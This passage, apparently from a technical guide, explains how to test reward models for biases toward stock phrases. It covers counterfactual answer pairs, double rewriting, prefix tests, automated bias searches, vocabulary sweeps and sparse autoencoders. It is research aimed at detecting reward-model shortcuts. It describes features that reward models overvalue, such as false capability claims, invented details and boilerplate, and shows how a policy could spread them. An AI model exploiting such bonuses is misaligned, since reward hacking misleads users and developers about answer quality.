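### The controlled test

The remedy is to build counterfactual pairs, each made up of two versions of the same answer that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the phrase. The test has four steps.

1. Choose prompts that cover the kinds of request the policy will meet, leaving out any that the reward model trained on.
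2. Collect an answer to each prompt and make the pair, by inserting the phrase, deleting it, or having a language model rewrite the answer.
3. Score both versions with the reward model and record the difference.
4. Show the same pairs to people, in random order and without mentioning the phrase, and ask which version they prefer.

Reward model scores are easier to collect than human votes, so the test usually measures the score difference more precisely than the human preference. If the score difference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.8, the average from 1,000 pairs is accurate to within about 0.05. A human preference of 60% measured on 100 pairs is accurate only to within about 10 percentage points.

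### Bias strength, skew rate and miscalibration rate

For pair i, let dᵢ be the score of the version with the phrase minus the score of the version without it. With N pairs, three numbers summarise the result:

bias strength = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

skew rate = (number of pairs with dᵢ > 0) / N

miscalibration rate = (number of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority favour different versions) / N

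The definition of bias strength comes from *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026). The other two definitions come from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of five biases that used the majority of three votes on each pair.

A phrase can have a high skew rate and a low bias strength, or the reverse. A phrase that adds 0.01 to every answer's score has a skew rate of 100% and almost no effect on training. A phrase that adds 4 to the scores of one answer in ten and subtracts 0.05 from the rest has a skew rate of 10% and a bias strength of 0.36.

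*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether a reward model favoured the keyword "AI". The researchers took 1,000 prompts that had not been used to train the reward model and had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, write two similar answers to each, one with the keyword and one without. Answers with the keyword scored 5.84 on average and those without it 5.23, and the answer with the keyword scored higher in 76.9% of pairs. The implicit reward of a policy trained by DPO was higher for the answer with the keyword 74.4% of the time.

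Two separately written answers can differ in more than a keyword, so the "AI" answers might have been better for other reasons. The same researchers scored the pairs with several outside reward models, which should also have given the "AI" answers higher scores if those answers were plainly better. Instead, the outside models more often gave higher scores to the answers without the keyword. Scoring the same pairs with a second reward model is an easy precaution, but it can't reveal a bias that both models share.

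### Why the target is the human rate

A skew rate of 50% is the right target only if people are indifferent to the phrase, and sometimes they aren't. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in refusal or AI-disclaimer language went with a rating 2.14 points lower on a 100-point scale. The difference was smaller in conversations about controversial topics. This is a correlation, and the measure combines refusals with disclaimers, so it doesn't show how much a disclaimer alone lowers ratings. Still, the result makes it plausible that people would choose the version with "As an AI language model" less than half the time. If they chose it in 35% of pairs, a reward model with a skew rate of 50% would be favouring the phrase too often.

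A reward model can favour a phrase as often as people do overall but on the wrong prompts. For example, people might want a disclaimer on every medical question and no recipe, while the reward model favours it on every recipe and no medical question. With equal numbers of each, people and the reward model both favour the disclaimer 50% of the time, but the miscalibration rate is 100%.

Disagreement among raters can also inflate the miscalibration rate. Suppose that on every pair, each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the version with the phrase. A perfect reward model then adds 0.405 to the score of every answer that contains the phrase, so its skew rate is 100%. Majorities of three raters favour the phrase in only about 65% of pairs, so the model has a miscalibration rate of 35% even though it represents the raters exactly. Where raters are divided, a developer should convert each score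 difference into a predicted win rate, σ(dᵢ), and compare the average with the share of individual votes for the phrase. In this example both are 60%.

### Ways of making the pairs

| Method | What else may change | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Insert fixed text | Nothing, but the result may read oddly | A set opening or closing line |
| Delete fixed text | Nothing, but the remainder may not make sense | A phrase the policy already uses |
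| Rewrite with a language model | Grammar, tone, formatting, length | A general manner, or a phrase woven into a sentence |
| Write two answers separately | Anything | A quick first look |

Inserting a phrase measures its bonus on answers that lacked it, while deleting the phrase measures the bonus on answers that had it. Reber and colleagues warn that the two average bonuses can differ substantially. Insertion better predicts whether a phrase will spread, because a phrase spreads by appearing in answers that would otherwise lack it. Deletion better shows what happens to existing answers when a developer removes the phrase.

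*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests both directions on two answers with different scores. It adds the suspected feature to the lower-scoring answer, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and checks whether the first score rises and the second falls. Both changes together are stronger evidence than either alone, but a rewriter that moved every answer closer to average quality would also produce them. A developer can rule this out by running the same rewriter with an instruction that leaves the feature alone.

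Another variant tests whether the phrase decides real comparisons. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralises surface properties, such as template-like expressions, in the chosen answer of a preference pair but leaves the rejected answer unchanged. It then records the absolute change in the chosen answer's lead and whether the rejected answer now scores higher. If it does, the reward model's choice depended on the wording. Because the recorded change is absolute, it doesn't show whether the wording had helped or hurt the chosen answer.

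### Rewriting twice

A short script can append "Hope this helps!" to an answer and change nothing else. Cheerfulness has no fixed wording, so a language model has to rewrite the answer, and it usually changes other things too. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o for their rewrites, and it nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction. If a reward model penalises typos, the rewritten answer will score higher even if cheerfulness has no effect on the score.

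Their method, Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators or RATE, deals with this by rewriting each answer twice. If the original has the feature, the rewriter removes it and then, working from its own output, puts it back. If the original lacks the feature, the rewriter adds it and then takes it out. RATE compares the two rewrites and discards the original:

effect, if the original had the feature = r(rewritten twice) − r(rewritten once)

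effect, if the original lacked it = r(rewritten once) − r(rewritten twice)

Both versions now contain the rewriter's corrections and habits, so the effects of these tend to cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is correct if the rewriter's unrequested changes follow the same pattern in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature.

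One of their tests measured whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its score, which it ought not to. They scrambled some of the words in reviews that started with a vowel, so that typos and opening vowels went together. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe", and a public reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see some", fixing the typos along the way, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored "It was", and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, but comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Across all the reviews, the naive and single-rewrite estimates grew more wrong as the researchers added typos, while RATE's estimate, which compares the two rewrites, stayed near zero.

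A second test measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should respond to how positive a review is, not its length. The researchers varied the mix of reviews. At one extreme, length and sentiment were unrelated, and at the other, every positive review was long and every negative review was short. The naive estimate changed greatly with the mix. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but fell slightly, and RATE's estimate did not change.

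The true effects are unknown for public reward models, so the comparison shows only how much the estimates depend on the method. Naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for positive sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. One of the models was designed to reduce several of its predecessor's biases, including length bias, and RATE's estimates showed less improvement than the naive ones.

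The paper lists eight randomly chosen answers from a Reddit question forum, with scores from a public reward model called ArmoRM. The average bonus for length is 0.014 by the naive method, 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, but one of them shows where the difference comes from. A casual reply about shooting games, typed without capitals, scored 0.117. The longer rewrite scored 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened that again the score fell only to 0.147, so most of the gain had come from tidying the prose.

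Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so expense is rarely an obstacle. A greater concern is whether the rewriter's unintended changes cancel out. A rewriter may add some hedging along with "As an AI language model", then delete only the phrase when asked to remove it. If the original lacked the phrase, the added hedging would then be in both versions, but if the original had it, the hedging would perhaps be in only one.

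Models that rewrite replies can also add their own stock phrases. In one of the paper's samples, the original reply asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". Asked to make the reply more positive, GPT-4o instead answered the user's question, beginning with "Certainly!", and kept that opening in the second rewrite. In a test of "Certainly!", both versions in such a pair would contain the phrase, so the pair would show no bonus for it. Searching the "without" versions for the exact string catches this.

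### Prefix tests

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) applied the insertion method to short prefixes about identity, such as "I am a woman." They trained reward models on Reddit votes and on Anthropic's preference data, then measured auto-influence and cross-influence. Auto-influence is how often the same answer scores higher with one prefix than with another, minus 50%. Cross-influence is the change in the model's accuracy when the better and worse answers carry different prefixes.

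Their main example was a model built on Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta, and trained on a legal-advice forum. When the two answers were identical, it favoured the one beginning "I am a woman." over the one with no prefix in 98.8% of cases. With different answers, the prefix changed how often the model picked the one that readers had voted for:

| Prefix on the better answer | Prefix on the worse answer | Accuracy |
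|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79% |
| "I am a woman." | None | 88% |
| None | "I am a woman." | 61% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | 79% |

When two answers were identical, the model nearly always preferred the one with the prefix. Adding the prefix to only the worse of two different answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, a net loss of almost a quarter of the comparisons it got right when neither answer had a prefix. The test on identical answers (auto-influence) thus detects a bonus, and the test on different answers (cross-influence) indicates how often that bonus outweighs real differences in quality. In comparisons of answers from a forum about workplace questions, adding "I am a man." to the better answer and "I am a woman." to the worse one reduced a model's accuracy to 47%, slightly below chance.

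These experiments have two gaps that matter for stock phrases. First, nobody collected human votes on the edited pairs. Kumar and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased win rate, which is reasonable for comparing one identity with another, but readers of a legal-advice forum might prefer an answer with a personal opening to one without. Second, the experiments did not include a neutral prefix, such as "I am left-handed." In the models trained on Reddit votes, the sentences about gender and race generally beat having no prefix, so some of the preference may be for any first-person opening.

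### An exact string or a general manner

Comparing a phrase with a neutral sentence and a paraphrase shows whether the reward model favours the phrase's wording, its meaning or just the added length. Suppose adding "Hope this helps!" raises the score by 0.40 on average, a predicted win rate of 60% over the same response without it, while a neutral closing sentence of the same length adds 0.10. A paraphrase such as "I hope that was useful" might add 0.35, which would suggest that the model mainly rewards the meaning, or 0.12, which would suggest that it mainly rewards the exact wording.

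| Sentence added to the answer | Score added | Predicted win rate | Score beyond the neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hope this helps!" | 0.40 | 60% | 0.30 |
| Neutral sentence | 0.10 | 52% | 0 |
| Paraphrase, if the model rewards the manner | 0.35 | 59% | 0.25 |
| Paraphrase, if the model rewards the string | 0.12 | 53% | 0.02 |

Of the phrase's 0.40 bonus, 0.10 is what any extra closing line would earn, as the neutral sentence shows. The remaining 0.30 comes from the phrase's friendly manner or its exact wording. If a paraphrase adds 0.35, it retains 0.25 of that 0.30, or 83%, so the reward model favours friendly closings in general. If it adds only 0.12, it retains 7%, so the model is rewarding the exact words. An intermediate value such as 0.22 would mean that the model rewards the friendly manner and adds a further bonus for the familiar wording.

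Whether the reward model favours the manner or the exact string affects what happens if a developer bans only the string. Suppose the paraphrase starts in 1% of answers and the KL weight is 0.1, as in the earlier worked example. The optimal policy uses the paraphrase in about 25% of answers if the reward model favours the manner, but in only about 3% if it favours the string. Predictions of how far the original phrase will spread should use the full bonus of 0.40, because the policy receives all of it in either case.

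A single paraphrase or neutral sentence may have some unrelated merit or defect, so five or ten of each would be safer. Adding a neutral sentence may also lower the score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a small example with the question "What is the capital of Italy?". The reward model gave its highest score to "Rome" and lower scores to "It is Rome" and a longer reply with a true remark about the city. If a neutral sentence lowers the score by 0.15 and the stock phrase raises it by 0.05, the phrase's own bonus is 0.20, four times what a test without the control would measure.

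Paraphrasing whole answers is a related check. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a set of test pairs for reward models, compares accuracy on the original answers with accuracy on paraphrases of them. The paper reports that the models' preferences persist under paraphrasing and concludes that the models do not rely on template cues. This result is evidence against reliance on exact strings, but weaker evidence against reliance on a manner of writing, because a paraphrase of a cheerful answer is usually still cheerful.

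### Irrelevant phrases and wrong answers

Testing the phrase in responses where it serves no purpose helps to distinguish a useful disclosure from boilerplate. For example, people might prefer the version containing "As an AI language model, I can't examine you" in 70% of pairs on medical questions and 20% on recipe requests. A sound reward model would then add 0.85 to the score on the medical questions and subtract 1.39 on the recipes. A reward model that adds 0.40 to both has learned a shortcut, and it rewards the sentence too little where it is useful.

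Attaching the phrase to a wrong answer tests whether it can outweigh correctness. The test compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, each scored with and without the phrase. The most worrying result is a wrong answer with the phrase scoring higher than the right answer without it. If the phrase adds 0.40 to every answer's score, this happens whenever the right answer would otherwise lead by less than 0.40. The four scores also show whether the phrase adds more to wrong answers than to right ones, which would be especially harmful if the phrase is a claim such as "As an AI, I provide objective analysis".

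*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) gives a method for making the four versions. For each of four kinds of task, the researchers took 100 correct answers and made them wrong by a fixed rule, such as replacing the final number in a maths answer or flipping one operator in a program. They kept the first edit that an automatic checker confirmed as wrong. The prefix was always the same line, which resembled a comment. In every kind of task, making the answer wrong lowered the reward more than adding the prefix did. The reward came from a network that acts as the judge in a Turing test, so the result may not apply to reward models trained on preferences. Another limitation is that changing only the final number leaves correct working above a wrong result, and a reward model might react to that contradiction.

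This control works well with questions that have known answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five public reward models, mainly on four sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, to relate each bias to accuracy. Bias strength may also be negative if a reward model penalises a phrase that readers would want to keep, such as an honest hedge.

### Where the test goes wrong

The most common failure is an edit that changes the content. Reber and colleagues' rewriter, told to make an answer more negative and change nothing else, turned a list of "popular" garden crops into a list of "unpopular" ones. The score fell, but the answer had also become false. Similarly, a developer who deletes the whole sentence "As an AI language model, I can't see the photograph" removes a fact along with the boilerplate, so the drop in score may be deserved. Deleting only "As an AI language model" keeps the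 fact. Counting words in both versions is enough to check length, but someone has to read a sample of the pairs to catch changes in meaning. When a test depends on rewriting, using rewriters from three different companies, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces the chance that one rewriter's habits produce the result.

An average over all prompts can also hide a bonus for one kind of request. Wang and colleagues found that a leading public reward model strongly favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but showed no such preference on a broad mixture of prompts. If a phrase has a bias strength of 0.50 on a tenth of prompts and zero on the rest, its overall bias strength is 0.05, about the margin of error with 1,000 pairs. Reporting results separately for each kind of prompt reveals the bonus if each group has enough pairs. A surprising result in one of many groups needs a second test on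 new prompts.

Unnatural text is harder to deal with, because the reward model may be penalising the oddness of the edit. In Kumar and colleagues' models trained on Anthropic's data, where machines had written the answers, a gender prefix lowered an answer's chances instead of raising them. The researchers attribute this to a human self-description looking out of place in a machine's reply. For stock phrases, the equivalent mistake is to append "Hope this helps!" to an answer that already ends with "Let me know if you have any questions!". Inserting the phrase only into answers without a closing line avoids that clash. A further check is to delete the phrase from answers in which the policy produced it unprompted, since it occurs naturally there. If insertion and deletion both lower the score, awkward insertions are a likely reason for the apparent penalty.

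## Searching for favoured phrases that nobody has listed

A controlled test works only for a phrase that someone already suspects. OpenAI, for example, counted uses of the word "goblin" because one employee suggested it. Some of the things that reward models favour are so odd that nobody would think of listing them, so researchers have tried several ways of finding candidates automatically. A language model can guess from scored answers what raises the score, a program can score every word in the reward model's vocabulary, and a tool called a sparse autoencoder can break the reward model's internal activity into readable parts.

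### Guessing from scored answers

Wang and colleagues automated both the guessing and the testing. Their search only has to send answers to the reward model and read the scores.

The search looks for features that the reward model favours and a sensible reader doesn't. A feature counts as a bias if its bias strength is positive and an LLM judge chooses the version with the feature less than half the time. The judge is a language model that picks the better of two answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled this role in place of human raters.

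The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging, workplace emails and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory. Language models turned each topic into scenarios and each scenario into several prompts. The search handles one topic at a time, in six steps.

1. Six open language models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
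2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and suggests features that might explain the differences. The search merges duplicates and keeps 64 candidates.
3. A rewriter adds each candidate feature to a batch of answers, and the reward model and the judge compare the versions with and without it.
4. The search drops up to 40% of the candidates for low bias strength and up to 30% of the rest for pleasing the judge. It keeps the 16 with the best combinations of the two measures.
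5. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and the search returns to step 3.
6. After five rounds, the last ten candidates face a stricter test on new prompts, with rewriters from three companies.

In step 2, the language model isn't told that it is looking for reward model biases, since it might then repeat ones described in its training data. The scores it sees are also reversed, so that the answers with the highest reward appear to be the worst. When asked what is wrong with those answers, it tends to name features that the reward model favours but a reader might not like.

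In step 4, a candidate ranks in the top layer if no other candidate beats it on both measures. The search can therefore keep both a feature with a large bonus that the judge mildly disfavours and a feature with a small bonus that loses nearly every comparison.

The search tests 320 candidates for each of the 20 topics, or 6,400 in total, so some will look like biases by chance. In step 6, the researchers therefore multiplied each p-value by the number of candidates in the test. They also manually removed near-duplicates and features they didn't consider undesirable. Seventeen candidates from 7 topics remained.

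### Results for a leading reward model

The audit covered Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first at the time on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The researchers retested the 17 candidates on prompts the search had not used. An effect counted as significant if it appeared with at least two of the three rewriters at the 1% level, after correction for multiple tests. Thirteen candidates passed for the reward model, 12 passed for the judge, and 10 passed for both. The other seven failed at least one of these tests despite surviving every earlier stage, so the output of such a search needs a final check on fresh prompts.

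The table shows seven of the candidates. The judge's win rate is the share of pairs in which it chose the version with the feature, with ties counted as half.

| Feature | Topic | Bias strength, three rewriters | Judge's win rate | Significant for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | Reward model only |
| Starts with "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias" | Opinions on politics | 1.16, 1.33, 1.32 | 36%, 41%, 40% | Both |
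| Claims to "continuously learn" | The model's own consciousness | 0.84, 0.95, 0.57 | 12%, 11%, 12% | Both |
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | Both |
| Suggests a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% | Both |
| Quotes a named official, with no citation | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% | Both |
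| Includes a "What would change my view" sentence | Opinions on politics | 3.08, 1.99, 1.71 | 43%, 59%, 33% | Reward model only |

"Hope this helps!" does not meet the researchers' definition of a confirmed bias, because the judge showed no preference for or against it. The win rate was exactly 50% with every rewriter, which suggests that the judge rated most of those pairs as ties. But if readers have no preference either, the correct bonus is zero, and the reward model added 0.92 on average, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 72%. A definition that requires the judge to prefer responses without the feature will miss harmless-looking phrases like this one, which readers are also most likely to overlook.

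Wang and colleagues did not test a neutral closing line for comparison, so some of the 0.92 increase may be a bonus for any extra sentence. Exclamation marks are unlikely to explain it, because the same reward model deducted 1.02 for exclamations on a broad mixture of prompts. It also deducted 0.48 for affirmative openings, so a reward model can favour one well-known chatbot habit while penalising another.

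The "As an AI" opening earned an average of 1.27, a predicted win rate of 78%, on questions that asked for the assistant's view of politicians and political events. The judge chose it in 39% of pairs, a mild preference against it. The judge chose the claim to "continuously learn" much less often. That claim was also false, because the open models that wrote the answers don't learn from their conversations.

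Among the confirmed biases in the table, stock advice received the largest bonus, about 2.8. In one example, a user insists that the rapper Tupac is hiding in Cuba. The original answer declines to help, and the rewritten answer adds that a mental health professional might be helpful if the topic is causing distress. Two of the three printed examples start from a bare refusal like this one, so part of the bonus may be for adding anything at all to a refusal.

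### How far to trust the rewrites

Few of the original answers had the feature in question, so Wang and colleagues saved money by comparing each rewritten answer with the untouched original. Any incidental tidying by the rewriter therefore affected only the version with the feature. Reber and colleagues solved this problem by rewriting twice. Wang and colleagues did tell the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone, and a language model that graded the rewrites gave most of them 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only what was necessary.

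Comparing results from the three rewriters is a further check. The results for "Hope this helps!" are almost the same with all three. For a candidate about long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos, the bonus was 6.37 with one rewriter and 0.27 and 0.99 with the others, so the first figure probably reflects some other change that rewriter made. Advice to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory counted as significant even though its bonus was 1.73 and 2.08 with two rewriters and −0.17 with the third.

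The search may also describe a bias too narrowly. After it flagged the unsourced quotations, the researchers wrote a broader feature by hand, the inclusion of specific but false details about the made-up event. That feature raised the reward by 2.52, about twice as much as the quotations did, and the judge chose it in only 16% of pairs. A developer who removed just the quotations from the training data would have left most of the problem in place. A phrase such as "continuously learn" may likewise be one example of a wider habit of overstating what the model can do.

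### From a typo to triple spaces

A search can find features that nobody would have suspected, such as the triple spaces. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, and the language model in step 2 proposed typographical errors as a feature. Over several rounds, the search moved from that feature to triple spaces.

| Round | Candidate | Bias strength | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
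| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

Contrary to the original guess, the reward model penalised typos and doubled words. The search kept those candidates anyway, because it drops only some candidates for weak bias and these did extremely badly with the judge. A variation on doubled words later earned a bonus. The figures in this table come from small batches. In the final test, triple spaces earned a bonus of about 1.16, and the judge almost never chose them.

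Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, with 240 measurements for each. The bonus was 2.37 for conspiracy theories and 2.31 for questions about the model's consciousness, but there was a penalty of 3.68 for workplace emails and 2.34 for short explanations of science. Eleven topics showed a clear bonus and seven a clear penalty. The average effect over the 20 topics was 0.07, with a margin of error of about the same size. A developer who tested an even mixture of these topics would have concluded that triple spaces hardly affected the reward model's scores.

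The researchers also compared this gradual search with a flat one that generates all 320 candidates at the start and tests them once. Five rounds with four variations each did best, three rounds with eight variations came next, and the flat search came last. The researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced surviving candidates, so the ranking is tentative.

### Features that the search misses

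An audit that reports 17 candidates doesn't show how many biases it missed. To estimate this, Wang and colleagues planted three biases and checked whether step 2 proposed them. The planted biases favoured section headings, lists, and affirmative openings such as "Sure" and "Certainly".

They used the same reward model as both the reward model and the judge. They added a fixed bonus b to the reward model's score for any answer with the planted feature, and subtracted b from the judge's score for that answer. They also added random noise to both scores to imitate the effect of everything else in an answer that might matter. For the affirmative openings, they held b constant and increased the noise. The language model often proposed the feature even when the noise was much larger than b.

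That result is less reassuring than it looks. If the scores barely reflect the bonus, the language model can't be relying on them much, and the researchers conclude that it doesn't strictly propose features that separate high scores from low ones. Chatbots are notorious for beginning answers with "Certainly!", so a language model might mention this habit whatever the scores were. Planting a bias for an unfamiliar phrase would have been a harder test.

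The language model's success depended heavily on how often the feature appeared in the sampled answers, and was highest when many answers had it and many didn't. Each success rate comes from only ten attempts, so the uncertainty is wide. Five successes, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%. But the pattern makes sense, because the language model can only detect a feature that appears in the answers it is given, and it needs answers without the feature for comparison. If a phrase appears in 1 answer in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 sampled answers won't contain it.

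Variation can make up for some of this. The search proposed "Hope this helps!" even though the phrase appeared in 0.0% of the sampled answers that the researchers checked. They don't report how, but the search may have started from a more common friendly ending, just as it reached triple spaces from a typo. A phrase that doesn't resemble any common one would be much harder to reach. A developer can make finding such phrases more likely by sampling from a wide range of models, including older ones with different habits, and by adding the phrases found by counting to the initial candidates.

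### Whether a policy would find the bonus

A bonus for a phrase affects a policy only if the policy sometimes produces that phrase. The "As an AI" opening appeared in 0.4% of the sampled answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because the favoured text is so far from what the policy normally writes.

The formula for the optimal policy gives a rough idea of which biases are urgent. The table applies it to each feature's average bonus, with a KL weight of 0.5 and the rates in the sampled answers as the policy's assumed starting rates. For the two features with a rate of 0.0%, the assumed starting rate is 1 in 10,000.

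| Feature | Starting rate | Average bonus | Predicted rate on that topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a mental health professional | 6.0% | 2.82 | 95% |
| Claims to "continuously learn" | 10.2% | 0.79 | 35% |
| "As an AI, I provide objective analysis…" | 0.4% | 1.27 | 4.8% |
| Triple spaces | 0.01% (assumed) | 1.16 | 0.1% |
| "Hope this helps!" | 0.01% (assumed) | 0.92 | 0.06% |

By this estimate, the stock advice is a much more urgent problem than the triple spaces. The ranking depends on the KL weight. At a weight of 0.1, the odds of "Hope this helps!" rise about 10,000-fold, and the phrase appears in half of the answers.

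That last prediction assumes that training reaches the optimum, which it can't do for a phrase that the policy never produces. Reinforcement learning rewards only the answers that the policy samples. In a run of 150,000 answers, a phrase that starts out in one answer in a million has an 86% chance of never appearing, in which case the size of its bonus makes no difference. In best-of-n sampling with n = 64, the "As an AI" opening could reach at most 23% of answers to the political questions.

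The starting rates come from six open models, and another policy could have quite different ones, especially if its fine-tuning examples include old chatbot transcripts. The same bonus may be harmless for one policy but spread a phrase in another, so a developer should measure the rates in the policy about to be trained, and again whenever the fine-tuning data changes.

### Using a language model as the judge

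The search makes too many comparisons for people to vote on them all, so it uses an LLM judge, whose fees were its main cost. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, provided it is capable, because the biases they report are plainly undesirable. This is convincing for triple spaces, which the judge rejected in 98% of pairs, but less so for the "As an AI" opening, where a different judge, or a group of people, could easily have reversed the majority preference.

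The search also misses any bias that the judge shares with the reward model. Repeating the search with a judge from another company would expose a bias that only the original judge shared with the reward model. The search can also wrongly flag a friendly closing line that most people appreciate, if the judge scores it poorly.

People can still vote on the 17 remaining candidates. With 400 votes per candidate, each human win rate would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. That would take 6,800 votes, far fewer than the 140,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected for their reward models. The votes would settle most of the doubtful cases, but they couldn't recover any candidate that the judge had already eliminated.

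*RewardExplainer* brings in human choices earlier, starting its search for biases from 50 preference pairs for each reward model. It keeps a suspected feature only if the reward model disagreed with the human choice on that pair and the feature passed tests of both adding and removing it. The person may have had another reason for the choice, though, such as a factual error in the answer that the reward model preferred. Fifty pairs also contain only 100 answers, so a phrase that appears in 1% of answers would turn up only once on average.

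Researchers can also search the labels without using a reward model. *UNMASK* (2026) searches each section of RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict which answer the labels favour. The strongest in the safety section was apologetic refusal, which multiplied the odds of the label it predicted by 161. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so this association isn't necessarily a fault. In the mathematics section, the search found a didactic opening line, which has no similar justification. Only tests on a reward model can show whether it favours these features. The associations also suggest that a reward model could rank higher on the benchmark by learning a shortcut, so a high rank is no substitute for an audit.

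### Scoring every one-word answer

A search that relies on sampled answers can always miss something. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided sampling by having each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units in which language models read and write text, usually a word or part of a word. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. The researchers tested ten open reward models with between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters.

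The rankings differed more than one might expect from models trained for similar purposes. Of two reward models from the same developer, one ranked the answers "love" and "wonder" near the top, and the other ranked "freedom" first. The lowest-ranked answers were mostly slurs and words for violence in one model and mostly fragments of computer code in the other. Both models gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, probably because those words are common in the rejected answers of safety data. An audit of one reward model is therefore a poor guide to another, even one from the same developer.

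Christian and colleagues repeated the sweep with questions about "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". Most tokens scored badly on both questions or well on only one. A few scored well on both, including "sonder", a recently coined word for realising that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own, and the non-committal "depends" and "impossible". A word that scores well as the answer to two opposite questions is the closest single-word equivalent of a stock phrase. Comparing scores across unrelated or contradictory prompts is an easy way to find more of them.

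The reward models also tended to give higher scores to more common words. This held for all ten models when the question asked for the best thing, eight when it asked for the greatest and seven when it asked for the worst. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of the pattern. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was, the effect was significant in two, five and eight models respectively. They suspect that reward models inherit a familiarity with common words from the pretrained language models they are built from. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), uses the same exhaustive search and adds experiments on reward models trained for the study. If familiarity also raises the score of longer text, a common line such as "Hope this helps!" might have a small advantage before any rater has expressed a preference,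 but nobody has shown this for whole phrases.

Exhaustive search is impractical for phrases because the number of possible sequences grows too fast with length. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 16 billion sequences of two tokens and about 3 × 10²⁰ sequences of four, roughly the length of "Hope this helps!". For longer sequences, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly swaps tokens for others likely to raise the score. It found biases similar to those found by the exhaustive search. But methods of this kind search for the highest-scoring sequences, which may not resemble anything a policy would write.

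The sweep also scores each token as a complete answer, but a phrase spreads because of the bonus it adds to a longer answer's score. A token's score on its own doesn't show what it would add to a paragraph about tax, and developers train reward models mostly on much longer answers. A developer could instead add each of 1,000 common opening and closing lines to the same 200 answers. This would take 200,000 scores, about as many as a sweep of one vocabulary, and would measure the bonus directly, but only for lines on the list.

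### Looking inside the reward model

The searches described so far treat the reward model as a sealed box. A developer who has the network itself can look at its internal activity instead. At each layer, the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, and a single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock:

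x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here x is the list of numbers, each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature for the token. M is much larger than the length of x, and training forces nearly all the f values to zero for any one token. Ideally, each feature then has a recognisable subject, such as apologies or web addresses.

In a typical reward model, the final score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer. An autoencoder trained on that layer therefore splits the score into separate contributions, one for each active feature:

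r ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + ω_M f_M + constant

*IR³* (2026) uses this breakdown as a scorecard for auditing a reward. Features in earlier layers still pass through the rest of the network, so their effects don't simply add up. Measuring such a feature's effect requires removing it, running the remaining layers and seeing how much the score changes.

Riggs and Brinkmann did this in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They studied a reward model of about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's public preference data, and fitted autoencoders with 32,000 features to each of six layers. Removing the features one at a time would have been slow, so they began with attribution patching, which estimates every effect at once from the slope of the reward:

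effect of feature i ≈ fᵢ × (slope of the reward in the direction dᵢ)

They removed the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, one at a time, to measure their real effects. This took about 100 times less computation than testing all 32,000.

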